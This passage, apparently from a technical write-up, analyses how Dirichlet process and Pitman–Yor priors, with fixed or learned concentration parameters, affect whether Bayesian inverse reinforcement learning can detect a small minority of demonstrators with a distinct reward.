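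Now suppose the learner instead observes one choice from each of a thousand people, 50 of whom are in the minority. The number of choices is the same, and they still provide 39 nats of evidence. But the penalty for the partition rises to 199.5 nats, because the learner must pick out 50 people from a thousand. Recruiting more people while keeping the minority's share the same increases the penalty about as fast as the evidence.

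A learner that clusters demonstrations instead of demonstrators gets the same bad result from the original hundred people, a penalty of 199.5 nats, because it treats their thousand choices as if each came from a different person. Grouping by person reduces the penalty by about 180 nats and requires only a record of who made each choice. Neither Choi and Kim nor Katupilla and Lakshminath use such a record. Their trajectories are 40 and 20 steps long, respectively, so each contains many choices, but each must still offset its own share of the penalty.

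Grouping by person assumes that each person acts on one reward throughout, which may be false. Rajasekaran and colleagues point out that people may be inconsistent when they repeat a task, partly because of physical limits and short attention spans. Arora and colleagues saw workers on an onion-sorting line alternate between inspecting onions one by one and rolling many over at once. If someone switches between rewards in this way, a single label assigns one reward to both habits. Clustering the demonstrations separately may then be better, though it discards evidence when a person's preferences are stable.

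Collecting more demonstrations from the same people does not help if none of them belongs to the minority. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing it entirely. Reducing that chance to 5% requires 299 people, and being 95% sure of including at least five members requires just over 900.

If the total is fixed at 1,000 choices, it is therefore best to sample a moderate number of people and observe several choices from each. Suppose the minority's share is 5%. A thousand people with one choice each give the learner no way to separate the groups. Twenty people with 50 choices each give excellent evidence about everyone observed, but 36% of such samples contain no minority member. With a hundred people and ten choices each, only 0.6% of samples miss the minority, and ten choices per person are enough to separate the groups.

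The sample doesn't need to contain a large group, either. The penalty for a single unusual person among a hundred is 4.6 nats, and with choice probabilities of 80% and 20%, about seven choices provide enough evidence to offset both this and the penalty for a second reward. Once the sample includes someone from the minority, a longer record from that person can make up for the absence of others like them.

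### How many choices per person identify the types?

When each person chooses only once, no number of people will reveal a second type. Statisticians have studied how many repeated observations are needed to remove this ambiguity. They call the data "grouped samples", in which every observation in a group, such as one person's choices, comes from the same unknown component of the mixture.

Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, prove that 2K − 1 observations per group are enough to identify any mixture of K types, assuming only that the types' distributions differ. They also prove that for every K, some mixture cannot be identified from 2K − 2 observations per group. With two types, three choices per person are therefore always enough, but two may not be.

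Two choices per person cannot distinguish a small minority with a strong preference from one twice as large with a weaker preference. Suppose again that 5% of people turn right 80% of the time and the rest 20% of the time. If each person chooses twice, 61% never turn right, 32% do so once and 7% do so twice. The percentages are the same if 10% of people turn right 62% of the time and the rest 18.6% of the time.

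A third choice barely separates these two populations, since 3.3% of people turn right three times in one and 3.0% in the other. The average evidence for the correct population is 0.0007 nats per person, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 4,000 people. Identifiability guarantees that a large enough sample will settle the question, but a sample of a hundred is likely to be far too small.

Vandermeulen and Scott call a mixture identifiable if no other mixture with the same number of types or fewer produces the same data. A Dirichlet process mixture doesn't limit the number of types, so a learner using one has to rule out larger mixtures as well. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) summarises their later result that 2K observations per group are enough to do this. A learner that doesn't know the number of types therefore needs four choices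 per person to determine two types.

The example shows why four choices per person are enough. Let r be a person's probability of turning right. The expression (r − 0.2)²(r − 0.8)² is zero for people of either type and positive for everyone else, so its average over the population is zero only if everybody belongs to one of the two types. The highest power of r in the expression is the fourth, so the results of four choices per person determine that average.

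Richer behaviour can reduce these numbers when there are many types. According to *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020), three observations per group are enough for any number of types if the types' distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. At most two distributions over left and right can be linearly independent. If each observation is a whole trajectory, the distributions of dozens of types could easily be linearly independent, because there are so many possible trajectories.

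In the other case, two observations are enough if the distributions are "jointly irreducible", which roughly means that no type's behaviour is a mixture of another type's behaviour and something else. Boltzmann-rational people never meet this condition, because every type takes every action with positive probability.

*Convergence of de Finetti's mixing measure in latent structure models* (Wei and Nguyen, 2020) proves how quickly the estimates improve when the data can identify the types and a Bayesian learner knows how many there are. With n people and J choices from each, the error in the types' shares shrinks like 1/√n, and the error in each type's parameters (here, its reward) shrinks like 1/√(nJ), ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten times as many choices from the same people therefore reduce the error in the rewards by a factor of about three, but don't change the rate for the shares.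 In a sample of 100 people, the standard error of a 5% share is 2.2 percentage points, no matter how long the learner watches each person.

Wei and Nguyen's rates look the same for large and small groups because each includes a constant that depends on the true mixture, and that constant matters a lot when a group is small. If the minority makes up 5% of the sample, only one choice in twenty gives information about its reward, so the error is about 4.5 times what it would be if all the choices came from that group. Their theorem also doesn't cover the step at which absorption happens, because they fix the number of types in advance. It shows how well a learner can estimate the minority's reward once the learner has allowed for a minority.

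### When choices carry little evidence

A long demonstration may contain very few informative choices. Suppose that each demonstration has 20 steps, but the two types act differently at only two of them, with the usual probabilities of 80% and 20%. Each demonstration then supplies 1.7 nats, so three are needed to reach 3.9 nats. The other 18 steps contribute nothing because the two types' probabilities are equal there, so the logarithm of their ratio is zero.

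Rarely visited states are nearly as unhelpful. If minority members reach a revealing junction once in every ten demonstrations, each demonstration supplies an average of 0.083 nats, and it takes 48 of them to reach 3.9. Only the minority's own visits count, so a difference in preferences that would appear only in states they never visit does not show up in their demonstrations. Recording more demonstrations of the same task may therefore help less than changing the task so that people with different rewards have to choose differently.

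Noisy choices weaken the evidence in every situation. If one type values the left-hand route by 1 more than the right-hand route, and the other type has the reverse preference, the divergence per choice is β tanh(β/2). At β = 2, the value in the original example, this is 1.52 nats, and three choices provide enough evidence for the partition. At β = 0.5, where choices are noisier, it is 0.12 nats, and 33 choices are needed.

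For small β the divergence is close to β²/2, so halving β quadruples the number of choices required. The choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value. Someone with a strong preference between routes who chooses carelessly therefore supplies as little evidence as a careful person with a weak preference.

### What experiments have tested

Katupilla and Lakshminath's experiments show how much depends on the environment. Their agents move around a grid called ObjectWorld for 20 steps at a time, with β = 5. Sixteen yes-or-no features describe the colours of the two objects nearest to each cell. One type of agent seeks red objects and avoids blue ones, and another does the opposite. The agents' 20 trajectories were grouped perfectly after 500 passes with α = 5.

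This test required little evidence from each trajectory. With α = 5, dividing 20 trajectories into two groups of ten lowers the log prior by 12.1 nats compared with keeping them in one group. To offset that, each trajectory in the second group must supply 1.2 nats, or 0.06 nats per step over 20 steps, before the penalty for a second reward. Each member of a 5% minority would have to supply about three times as much.

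Katupilla and Lakshminath then added ten trajectories from a third type of agent, which likes black objects and avoids green ones. The index fell to 0.58, and it did not improve when they tried values of α from 5 to 15. They attribute this to the grid's lack of blue objects, which meant the blue-loving agents could only avoid red, as they could in 78% of the cells. The trajectories of the blue-loving agents overlapped heavily with those of the black-loving agents.

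Katupilla and Lakshminath generated 20 more grids to find a better one, but only one had red, blue and black objects together. On that grid, where the index was 0.48, the sampler kept merging the blue-loving and black-loving agents because their paths still overlapped. They conclude that detection is limited by whether different rewards lead to distinguishable behaviour, which one has to check in each environment.

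The scores support their diagnosis. A learner that sorted the red-loving agents perfectly and merged the other two types would have an index of 0.55, between the two reported values. The prior penalty for separating ten blue-loving from ten black-loving trajectories is again 12.1 nats. So if the merging reflects the posterior and not just a failure of the sampler, the two types, though equal in size at ten trajectories each, supplied too little evidence to outweigh 1.2 nats per trajectory plus the penalty for another reward.

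Katupilla and Lakshminath also report what happened when they varied α in shorter runs of 300 passes:

| α | Clusters found | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.547 |

The table mostly shows where one sampler happened to be when it stopped, so it isn't evidence that α = 7 is a good choice. All five results come from a single random seed, and the sampler had not converged. With α = 5, the index was 0.458 after 300 passes but 1.000 after 500 passes in the main experiment.

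Choi and Kim provide the clearest evidence that the amount of data matters. They placed agents on an eight-by-eight grid, with 16 reward weights and three randomly generated reward functions, and increased the number of trajectories per reward function from about 2 to 12. With the fewest trajectories, clustering was poor, and the learned rewards were no better than those learned from each trajectory separately. Clustering and the learned rewards both improved with more trajectories.

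Part of the reason is probably that fitting another reward adds a penalty for 16 weights, which is harder to offset with two trajectories per type than with twelve. The experiment does not show how performance depends on a group's share of the demonstrations, because all three groups grew together.

The other experiments also don't establish how many demonstrations are needed to detect a small group. Bighashdel and colleagues varied the number of reward types from one to six but gave each type 16 demonstrations. Arora and colleagues found that 64 trajectories were enough to learn two ways of sorting onions with very little error, although a few runs returned only one cluster. They don't report how many trajectories came from each technique, and they leave the question of how much data their method needs to future work. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and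 Rothkopf, 2011) doesn't form clusters, so it has no cluster sizes to vary.

Rajasekaran and colleagues come closest to testing small groups, though unintentionally. They simulated 25 aggressive and 25 evasive drives, and their method returned clusters of 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1. The two large clusters matched the two driving styles. The other ten drives came from the same two styles, and the researchers attribute them to inconsistent demonstrations by their driving controller. The result shows that a reward learner can return a cluster of five among fifty drives, but not that it can find five people who share a preference, because these five drives had no reward type of their own.

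None of these experiments deliberately made one reward type rarer than another, so none directly tests the numbers of choices calculated here for a 5% minority. A small simulation could test them by giving five of a hundred agents a different reward, labeling every trajectory with the agent that produced it, and increasing J until the five separate from the rest.

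## How does the concentration parameter change the threshold, fixed or learned?

All the thresholds so far use α = 1. Raising α makes the seating rule open new tables more readily, but this helps the five only a little, because the evidence they need depends on α only through its logarithm.

### What a larger α changes

The split odds are proportional to α, whatever the group's size, so raising α from 1 to 10 multiplies the odds by 10 and lowers the threshold by log 10, or 2.3 nats. Separating the five then takes 17.4 nats of evidence instead of 19.7. The table gives the threshold, in nats, for separating m people out of 100.

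| α | Expected clusters among 100 people | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 22.0 | 52.8 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 19.7 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 24.4 | 2.3 | 17.4 | 48.2 |

The reduction is half the requirement for one person but less than 5% of it for a group of twenty. For the group of five, it is about one choice per demonstrator. If the two groups turn right 80% and 20% of the time, the evidence outweighs the penalties for both the partition and the second reward after seven choices per demonstrator at α = 0.1, six at α = 1 and five at α = 10.

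In the Gaussian version of the example, raising α from 1 to 10 reduces the break-even distance from 3.03 standard deviations to 2.87. Reducing the distance to 2 would take an α of about 230,000. At that value the prior puts 98% probability on every demonstrator being in a separate cluster, so the comparison between one cluster and two no longer matters. In a very large population, α does not affect which partition scores highest, because it drops out of Rajkowski's criterion.

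The expected number of clusters responds much more strongly to α than the threshold does. *Prior selection for the precision parameter of Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (Vicentini and Jermyn, 2025) gives this number as the sum of α/(α + i − 1) for i from 1 to n, where n is the number of people. The sum is close to α log((n + α)/α), and for very large n it grows like α log n. With 100 people, raising α from 1 to 10 increases the expected number of clusters from 5.2 to 24.4. At α = 10, about 19 of the expected clusters contain five people or fewer, including nine that contain only one. At α = 1, only 2.3 are expected to contain five people or fewer.

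A large α also makes a dominant majority unlikely under the prior. In a Dirichlet process, the probability that a randomly chosen person belongs to a type held by more than a share t of the population is (1 − t)^α. For a share of 90%, this is 79% at α = 0.1, 10% at α = 1 and one in ten billion at α = 10. Setting α to 10 to help detect a 5% minority therefore makes a 95% majority practically impossible under the prior.

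### Surplus clusters when α is fixed

The factor of α that helps the five also helps every other way of adding a cluster, including ways that separate people for no good reason. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency*, give an example in which these surplus clusters persist. All observations come from a single type, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner knows the variance, and the base distribution for the means is also normal with mean 0 and variance 1. With α fixed, the posterior probability of a single cluster approaches 0 as observations accumulate, when ideally it would approach 1.

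The prior odds of putting any particular person in a cluster alone are α/(n − 1), which shrink as n grows. But there are n people to choose from, so the prior odds that somebody is alone stay near α. Giving that person a separate mean reduces the average likelihood by a factor of no more than about √2. The posterior odds of a second cluster therefore stay above roughly 0.7α, however many people the learner observes. (Miller and Harrison count only half of these partitions, which is enough for their proof.) At α = 1, this keeps the posterior probability of a single cluster below about 59%.

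Clusters of two, three or more people then add to the total. Most groups of k people fit a separate mean worse than the common one, but a few fit it much better by chance. Over all groups of that size the two effects balance, so each size k contributes about α/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the odds against a single cluster do too, though perhaps very slowly, because the sum grows only logarithmically.

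*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) extends the result to several types and to many kinds of data. If the data come from a fixed number of types, the posterior probability of that number does not converge to 1 under a Dirichlet process with fixed α, or under a Pitman–Yor process with fixed θ and a fixed discount between 0 and 1. The result includes any family of discrete distributions that all give positive probability to some common outcome, provided the base distribution is continuous. Boltzmann-rational choices meet the condition on outcomes, so the result applies to reward learning with, for example, a normal prior on the rewards.

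Miller and Harrison attribute this to the prior, which favours very unequal clusters. Given the number of clusters, the probability of particular sizes is proportional to one over the product of those sizes. If 100 people form exactly two clusters, for example, there is a 45% probability that the smaller has five people or fewer. In a simulation with four true types, they show a typical posterior draw with four large clusters and two tiny extra ones.

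This makes a fixed α a poor basis for claims about small groups, since surplus clusters tend to be the same size as the minority we want to detect. Miller and Harrison note that researchers often ignore tiny clusters when they count types, but this would also remove a real group of five. They don't regard their result as a defect of the Dirichlet process, which assumes an unlimited supply of types. If larger crowds really keep bringing new reward functions, the number of clusters should grow.

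Miller and Harrison's results concern what happens as n grows. Yang and colleagues bound the effect in finite samples by comparing the posterior probability of k + 1 clusters with that of k. When the base distribution is uniform over a range of width W and the observations lie safely inside it, they prove for the Dirichlet process that

P(k + 1 clusters | data) / P(k clusters | data) ≥ C α / (kW),

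and for the Pitman–Yor process that

P(k + 1 clusters | data) / P(k clusters | data) ≥ C (θ + kσ) / (kW),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the data. For a normal base distribution with standard deviation τ, they prove similar bounds as n grows, with k² in place of k and 1 + τ in place of W.

Under the Dirichlet process, the bound falls towards zero as k increases, so it becomes less informative about further clusters. When the base distribution is uniform, the Pitman–Yor bound never falls below Cσ/W, so a positive discount guarantees some posterior support for another cluster no matter how many there are already.

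The constant can be calculated for the comparison between one cluster and two. With 100 people and a range of 10, summing Yang and colleagues' expression over every possible division gives odds of at least about 0.65α in favour of two clusters, even if all 100 people have identical records. The posterior probability of a single cluster is therefore at most 94% at α = 0.1, 61% at α = 1 and 13% at α = 10. About 70% of the surplus probability comes from clusters of five people or fewer.

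Setting α = 10 multiplies the prior odds that the five form a separate cluster, rather than belonging to a single cluster with everyone else, by ten. It also multiplies the odds of a second cluster by ten when nobody differs. No fixed value of α can reduce missed groups without increasing false ones, or vice versa. Only the demonstrations provide evidence for distinguishing the two situations.

### Learning α from the number of clusters

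Researchers often treat α as unknown and give it a hyperprior, usually a gamma distribution. Gamma(a, b), with shape a and rate b, has mean a/b, so Gamma(1, 1) has a mean of 1. A small shape puts much of the probability near zero.

The partition formula still holds for each value of α, but the learner now averages it over the hyperprior. The factor of α in the split odds then becomes an expected value. Ascolani and colleagues show that if the demonstrators currently form k clusters, the factor for adding one more is

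E(α | k clusters),

the mean of α after the learner has taken account of how many clusters there are. The factorials in the split odds stay the same.

This factor is small when all 100 people are in one cluster, because a single cluster among that many people is evidence that α is small. Under Gamma(1, 1), the factor falls from the prior mean of 1 to 0.17. Separating the five therefore takes 21.4 nats for the partition instead of 19.7. Each additional cluster among the other demonstrators makes this increase smaller.

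| Clusters among 100 demonstrators | Mean of α under Gamma(1, 1) | Extra cost of another cluster (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.0 |

A minority is hardest to separate when everyone else shares one reward. If the learner has already found several types among the other demonstrators, it assigns a higher probability to new types and needs less evidence to add another.

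The procedure for learning α shows where these numbers come from. *A Bayesian Model for Supervised Clustering with the Dirichlet Process Prior* (2009) describes a two-step method that it credits to West (1992). A sampler first draws an auxiliary number x between 0 and 1, with density proportional to x^α (1 − x)^(n − 1), where α is the current value. It then draws a new α from one of two gamma distributions, with shapes a + k and a + k − 1 and the same rate, b − log x. With many people and few clusters, it nearly always uses the smaller shape. Since x is typically of the order of 1/n, the rate is close to b + log n, and the mean of α is roughly

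(a + k − 1) / (b + log n).

The demonstrations enter this update only through k. They can't tell the learner anything about α except by changing how many clusters it finds.

Under the formula, the extra penalty also grows slowly with population. With one cluster and Gamma(1, 1), the factor shrinks roughly like 1/log n, so the penalty grows like log log n. It is 1.7 nats for 100 people, 2.1 for 1,000 and 2.7 for a million. Over the same range, the penalty for separating a 5% minority rises in proportion to the population, from 19.7 nats to about 200,000.

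Learning α can slow a sampler, however. While everyone is in one cluster, α stays near 0.17 under Gamma(1, 1). A sampler like Choi and Kim's then proposes a new cluster for each person about once every 570 passes, instead of once every 100 at α = 1.

An advantage of learning α is that it produces fewer surplus clusters. When all 100 records are identical, the odds of two clusters against one fall from 0.65 with α fixed at 1 to 0.11 with a Gamma(1, 1) prior on α.

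### Does a learned α settle on the right number?

Ascolani and colleagues prove that a prior on α can remove the inconsistency, at least for some kinds of data, although Miller and Harrison suspected it would not. They write the posterior odds of a larger number of clusters as a product of two terms. The first depends on the data but not on α, and Miller and Harrison's proof works by showing that it doesn't vanish. The second is the expected value of a power of α. With a fixed α this term is constant, but with a hyperprior it shrinks as the population grows, by a factor of about 1/log n for each extra cluster. If it shrinks fast enough to outweigh the data term, the surplus clusters disappear.

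Their main theorem covers observations that fall within a bounded range around each type's centre, as with a uniform or truncated normal distribution. If the ranges for different types don't overlap and α is learned under a hyperprior that meets certain conditions, the posterior probability of the correct number of clusters goes to 1, which does not happen with a fixed α. Whenever the number of clusters settles on the truth, the learned α converges to 0, provided the hyperprior's density behaves like a power of α near zero.

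Reward types can't satisfy the separation condition if demonstrators are Boltzmann-rational. Any sequence of choices that one type might make is also possible, however improbable, for every other type, so the ranges overlap completely. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Ascolani and colleagues expect that future work could relax it. For now, the theorem doesn't guarantee that one could find five people with a different reward among a hundred.

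Even for a population with only one type, the question isn't fully settled. Ascolani and colleagues prove consistency for uniform observations and for a normal model applied to data that are all identical, but not for Miller and Harrison's example, in which the observations are normally distributed. In that example, the data term grows without limit while the α term shrinks like 1/log n, and neither team shows which changes faster.

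The proofs also place conditions on the hyperprior. For a gamma hyperprior, the rate must be at least 38 in the uniform example and above 16 in the example with identical data. Gamma(1, 1), the most common default, has a rate of 1, so the proofs don't cover it. Gamma(1, 38) would meet both conditions, but its factor for a second cluster is only 0.023. That adds 3.8 nats to the penalty for the five, about twice as much as Gamma(1, 1) adds.

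A prior with an upper limit avoids most of this penalty. Ascolani and colleagues show that any uniform distribution between 0 and a fixed maximum satisfies their condition for every rate. With a maximum of 1, the factor is 0.20 and the extra penalty is 1.6 nats, slightly less than under Gamma(1, 1). A hyperprior can therefore meet the theoretical condition without penalizing small groups especially heavily.

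Ascolani and colleagues note that their results depend on a correct model of how observations vary within a type. They expect even a slight error in that model to make the number of clusters grow indefinitely. People surely don't follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. If some majority members have a habit that the rule can't represent, then with enough demonstrations the model will give that habit its own cluster, even if α is learned.

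### Choosing the hyperprior

Few people have a direct opinion about α, so methods for choosing its hyperprior start from quantities that are easier to judge. In *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, Lee (2026) asks the analyst how many clusters they expect among the people in the study and how uncertain they are. Lee's software then finds the gamma distribution for α that gives the number of clusters the corresponding mean and variance. For example, an analyst who thinks there is an 80% probability of between 3 and 10 clusters among 100 people gets Gamma(6.82, 4.82).

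Vicentini and Jermyn object to choosing the prior from an opinion about the number of clusters, because the resulting prior depends on the sample size. If a learner keeps recruiting demonstrators, the same opinion leads to a different prior each time the sample grows. They propose starting from the shares of the largest types in the population, which don't depend on how many people the learner has seen. Lee accepts the objection for growing datasets but argues that the number of clusters is a natural starting point when a study has a fixed set of participants. Lee also checks what the chosen prior implies about the shares.

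Choosing α to match the probability that two people have the same type can give a different value from choosing it to match the number of groups, even when the analyst knows the true population. In a population with groups of 95% and 5%, two randomly chosen people have the same type with probability 0.905. The Dirichlet process reproduces this when α is about 0.105, but it needs an α of about 0.205 to give an expected two clusters among 100 people. For the five people in the smaller group, the choice between these values makes a difference of only 0.7 nats.

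Lee's check on shares could push the prior in the wrong direction here. Under Gamma(1, 1), a randomly chosen person has a 59% probability of belonging to a type held by more than half the population. Lee suggests adjusting the prior when this probability exceeds 40%, which usually raises the expected number of clusters. In the running example the true figure is 95%, so lowering the probability would make the prior less accurate. Lee presents the 40% as an illustration and asks analysts to justify their own limit. An analyst looking for a small minority has reason to expect one type to dominate, and so to set a higher limit.

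The next table applies several published choices to the running example. Gamma(1, 1) and Gamma(2, 4) are both common, and Lee cites earlier studies that used them. West and Escobar used Gamma(5, 0.5) for 74 observations to allow for about 8 to 35 clusters. Dorazio chose gamma priors to make all numbers of clusters as close to equally probable as possible, and Vicentini and Jermyn calculate his prior for 100 observations. The last row uses an approximation by Murugiah and Sweeting. The right-hand column gives the odds of two clusters against one when all 100 records are identical and the base distribution has a range of 10.

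| Prior on α | Factor for a second cluster | Cost of separating 5 of 100 (nats) | Odds of a surplus cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 19.7 | 0.65 |
| Gamma(1, 1) | 0.17 | 21.4 | 0.11 |
| Gamma(2, 4) | 0.23 | 21.2 | 0.15 |
| Gamma(6.82, 4.82), Lee | 0.75 | 20.0 | 0.49 |
| Gamma(5, 0.5), West and Escobar | 1.10 | 19.6 | 0.72 |
| Gamma(0.445, 0.003), Dorazio | 0.09 | 22.1 | 0.06 |
| Gamma(0.037, 0.037), Murugiah and Sweeting | 0.007 | 24.6 | 0.005 |

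The mean of the hyperprior is a poor guide to its effect. Gamma(2, 4) has a mean of 0.5, half that of Gamma(1, 1), but it makes the five slightly easier to separate because it puts less probability near zero. Dorazio's prior has a mean of about 148, yet it makes them harder to separate than either. Most of that mean comes from very large values of α, which have almost no posterior probability when everybody is in one cluster.

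The last row shows how an apparently neutral prior can strongly favour a single cluster. Murugiah and Sweeting calibrated their prior on samples of up to 25 observations, aiming for a 34% probability of a single cluster, and fitted a simple formula to the results. Vicentini and Jermyn extended the exact calculation to 100 observations and obtained Gamma(0.403, 0.370). At that sample size the formula gives Gamma(0.037, 0.037), which raises the prior probability of a single cluster to 83%. Vicentini and Jermyn also prove that this probability goes to 1 as both parameters of a gamma prior approach zero. Such priors are therefore the least favourable for detecting a minority, though some researchers choose them because they look uninformative.

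Greve, Grün and colleagues (2020), in *Spying on the prior of the number of data clusters*, recommend calculating what a prior implies about partitions before using it. Their R package, fipp, computes the prior distribution of the number of clusters, as well as the mean and variance of any quantity that is a sum over clusters, such as the number of clusters with five people or fewer. That number is more useful here than the total because it shows how many small groups the model would produce without any evidence.

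For the group of five, the choice among these priors matters less than a little more data. The penalties in the table differ by at most 5 nats. If the groups turn right 80% and 20% of the time, one more choice from every demonstrator adds about 3.8 nats of evidence, so two more choices from each outweigh the largest difference between the priors.

The estimated number of clusters is much more sensitive to the prior, especially when each person's record is imprecise. Lee simulated 100 sites, such as schools in an educational trial, whose effects came from 5, 10 or 30 types of nearly equal size. When the measurements were very noisy, the estimates mostly reflected the prior. A Gamma(1, 1) prior gave an average posterior estimate of about 1.5 clusters in all three cases. When Lee calibrated the prior to expect 30 clusters and there were 30, the estimate was about 25. In a further test with ten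 true types, raising the expected number from 5 to 20 raised the estimate from 1.5 to 15.

The estimated effects of individual sites hardly depended on the choice of prior. At the noisiest setting, the average error was only about 1% larger under the worst of five priors than under the best. When the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.25, switching from Gamma(1, 1) to a prior that favoured more clusters changed the estimated 99th percentile by 0.025 to 0.037, but the median by only 0.002 to 0.004. Both priors overestimated the 99th percentile on average, and the one that favoured more clusters had the larger error.

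Lee's types were nearly equal in size, so the simulation doesn't directly test a 5% minority. But a small group with unusual preferences would sit in this part of the distribution, where the prior that produced more clusters gave less accurate estimates. Lee recommends choosing at least one alternative prior before fitting the model and reporting the number of clusters under each. Switching from Gamma(5, 0.5) to Gamma(1, 1) changes the prior log odds of separating a group of five by only 1.8 nats, so if the group appears under the first prior and disappears under the second, the demonstrations leave the question almost evenly balanced.

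## Do Pitman–Yor priors make small groups easier to find?

The choice of α, or of a prior on it, moves the threshold for the five people by only a few nats. According to *Distributed, partially collapsed MCMC for Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2020), a larger Pitman–Yor discount σ makes the distribution of type sizes increasingly heavy-tailed, so rare types together hold more of the population. This can make a single person with a rare reward type easier to detect, but usually not a group of five among a hundred.

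### The split odds with a discount

De Blasi, Favaro and colleagues (2015), in *Are Gibbs-type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?*, give the Pitman–Yor probability of dividing n people into k clusters as

P(partition) = (θ + σ)(θ + 2σ)…(θ + (k − 1)σ) / [(θ + 1)(θ + 2)…(θ + n − 1)] × ∏ (1 − σ)(2 − σ)…(n_j − 1 − σ).

The factors come from the seating rule, as they did for the Dirichlet process. The second person at a table contributes 1 − σ instead of 1, the third contributes 2 − σ instead of 2, and so on. Each table after the first contributes θ plus σ times the number of tables already open, instead of just θ.

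Suppose that k clusters exist and that m people leave one of them, which has N members, to form a new cluster. Dividing the new partition's probability by the old one's gives

split odds = (θ + kσ) Γ(m − σ) Γ(N − m − σ) / [Γ(1 − σ) Γ(N − σ)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, with Γ(m) = (m − 1)! for positive whole numbers m. At σ = 0 the formula reduces to the Dirichlet process odds.

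With N = 100, k = 1, θ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the odds for five people are

1.5 × (0.5 × 1.5 × 2.5 × 3.5) / (98.5 × 97.5 × 96.5 × 95.5 × 94.5),

or about 1 in 850 million. The Dirichlet process with α = 1 gave 1 in 358 million, so the discount raises the cost from 19.7 nats to 20.6. Separating one person becomes cheaper, at 4.2 nats instead of 4.6. But a pair already costs 9.5 instead of 9.2, and a group of twenty costs 52.0 instead of 50.5.

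The discount hardly changes the denominator, so the leading part of the cost is still m log N. Compared with a Dirichlet process, the discount changes the total by roughly

σ log m + log Γ(1 − σ) − log((θ + kσ)/α).

None of these terms grows in proportion to m. For 50 people out of 1,000, again with θ = 1, σ = 0.5 and α = 1, they add 2.1 nats to a penalty of 199.5.

The factor θ + kσ rises as clusters accumulate. With six clusters it is 4 instead of 1.5, and the prior penalty for separating five people from a cluster of 100 is 19.6 nats, slightly less than under the Dirichlet process. For a group of twenty, the penalty becomes smaller than under the Dirichlet process only at about twelve clusters. Learning α also lowers the penalty for later clusters, without reducing the weight of small tables.

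### Why small clusters stay small

The discount subtracts the same amount from every table's weight, so small tables lose a much larger proportion. At σ = 0.5, a table of one loses half its weight, a table of five loses a tenth, and a table of 95 loses about half a percent. The next person is therefore 21 times as likely to join the table of 95 as the table of five, compared with 19 times under the Dirichlet process. Between the table of 95 and a table of one, the ratio rises from 95 to 189.

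The seating rule gives two occupied tables weights in the ratio (n_i − σ)/(n_j − σ), which increases with σ whenever table i is the larger. De Blasi and colleagues call this a reinforcement mechanism. According to *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters* (2024), a higher discount σ favours the larger clusters and also makes a new cluster more likely. Both effects reduce the chance that somebody joins an existing small cluster, as *Interactions in Information Spread* (2022) points out.

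When the five are moved out of the large cluster one at a time, the extra penalty under the Pitman–Yor prior is largest at the second move. The prior odds against moving the first person are 66 to 1, compared with 99 to 1 under the Dirichlet process. The odds against having the second person join the first are 195 to 1, compared with 98 to 1. The odds against each of the remaining three moves are also longer than under the Dirichlet process, but by less. At the second move, starting another cluster is more likely under the prior than joining the first person's, with a weight of 2 compared with 0.5.

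A Pitman–Yor learner may therefore leave a minority as scattered singletons. Under its prior, placing the five at five separate tables is 8 times as probable as placing them together. Under the Dirichlet process with α = 1, placing them together is 24 times as probable as scattering them.

The data can put the five records back in one group, because five separate rewards fit them only slightly better than one shared reward and carry a larger penalty. Suppose each record is a single normally distributed measurement and the base distribution has a range of 10. If the five records vary as much as expected within a type, the evidence for a shared reward over five separate ones is 2.7 nats. Ignoring partial groupings, such as four together and one alone, the posterior odds of one group against five singletons are then about 370 to 1 under the Dirichlet process but only about 2 to 1 under the Pitman–Yor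 prior. Under the Pitman–Yor prior, a researcher who discards singletons as noise could therefore easily discard the whole minority.

A large α can also break up a minority. A Dirichlet process with α = 7.62 has the same expected number of clusters as this Pitman–Yor prior, and it makes five people 140 times as likely to sit at five separate tables as to share one. The Pitman–Yor discount separates them less strongly than this α does.

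One might hope that a preference for unequal clusters would favour a division into 95 and 5. Lee and Sang (2022), in *Why the Rich Get Richer?*, prove that Pitman–Yor priors do have this preference: among partitions with the same number of clusters, the less balanced one is more probable. But the five are competing with the partition that leaves everyone together, and that has one cluster fewer. The preference for imbalance helps them only against more even divisions, such as 50 and 50. It counts against them when the alternative is to set one of them apart and absorb the other four, and the discount adds 1.3 nats to that alternative's advantage. (Whether a prior without this preference does better is the subject of the next section.)

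### Comparing priors that expect the same number of clusters

Comparing the two priors with θ equal to α isn't quite fair, because the Dirichlet process with α = 1 produces an average of 5.2 clusters among 100 people, whereas the Pitman–Yor process with θ = 1 and σ = 0.5 produces 20.7. A researcher with an opinion about the number of clusters would adjust θ to match it. The next table uses θ adjusted in this way and gives the log-prior penalty, in nats, for separating groups of different sizes from a single cluster of 100.

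| Prior | Expected clusters | 1 person | 2 people | 5 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, α = 1 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 19.7 | 50.5 |
| Pitman–Yor, σ = 0.25, θ = 0.212 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 10.2 | 21.0 | 52.2 |
| Pitman–Yor, σ = 0.5, θ = −0.348 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 11.7 | 22.8 | 54.3 |
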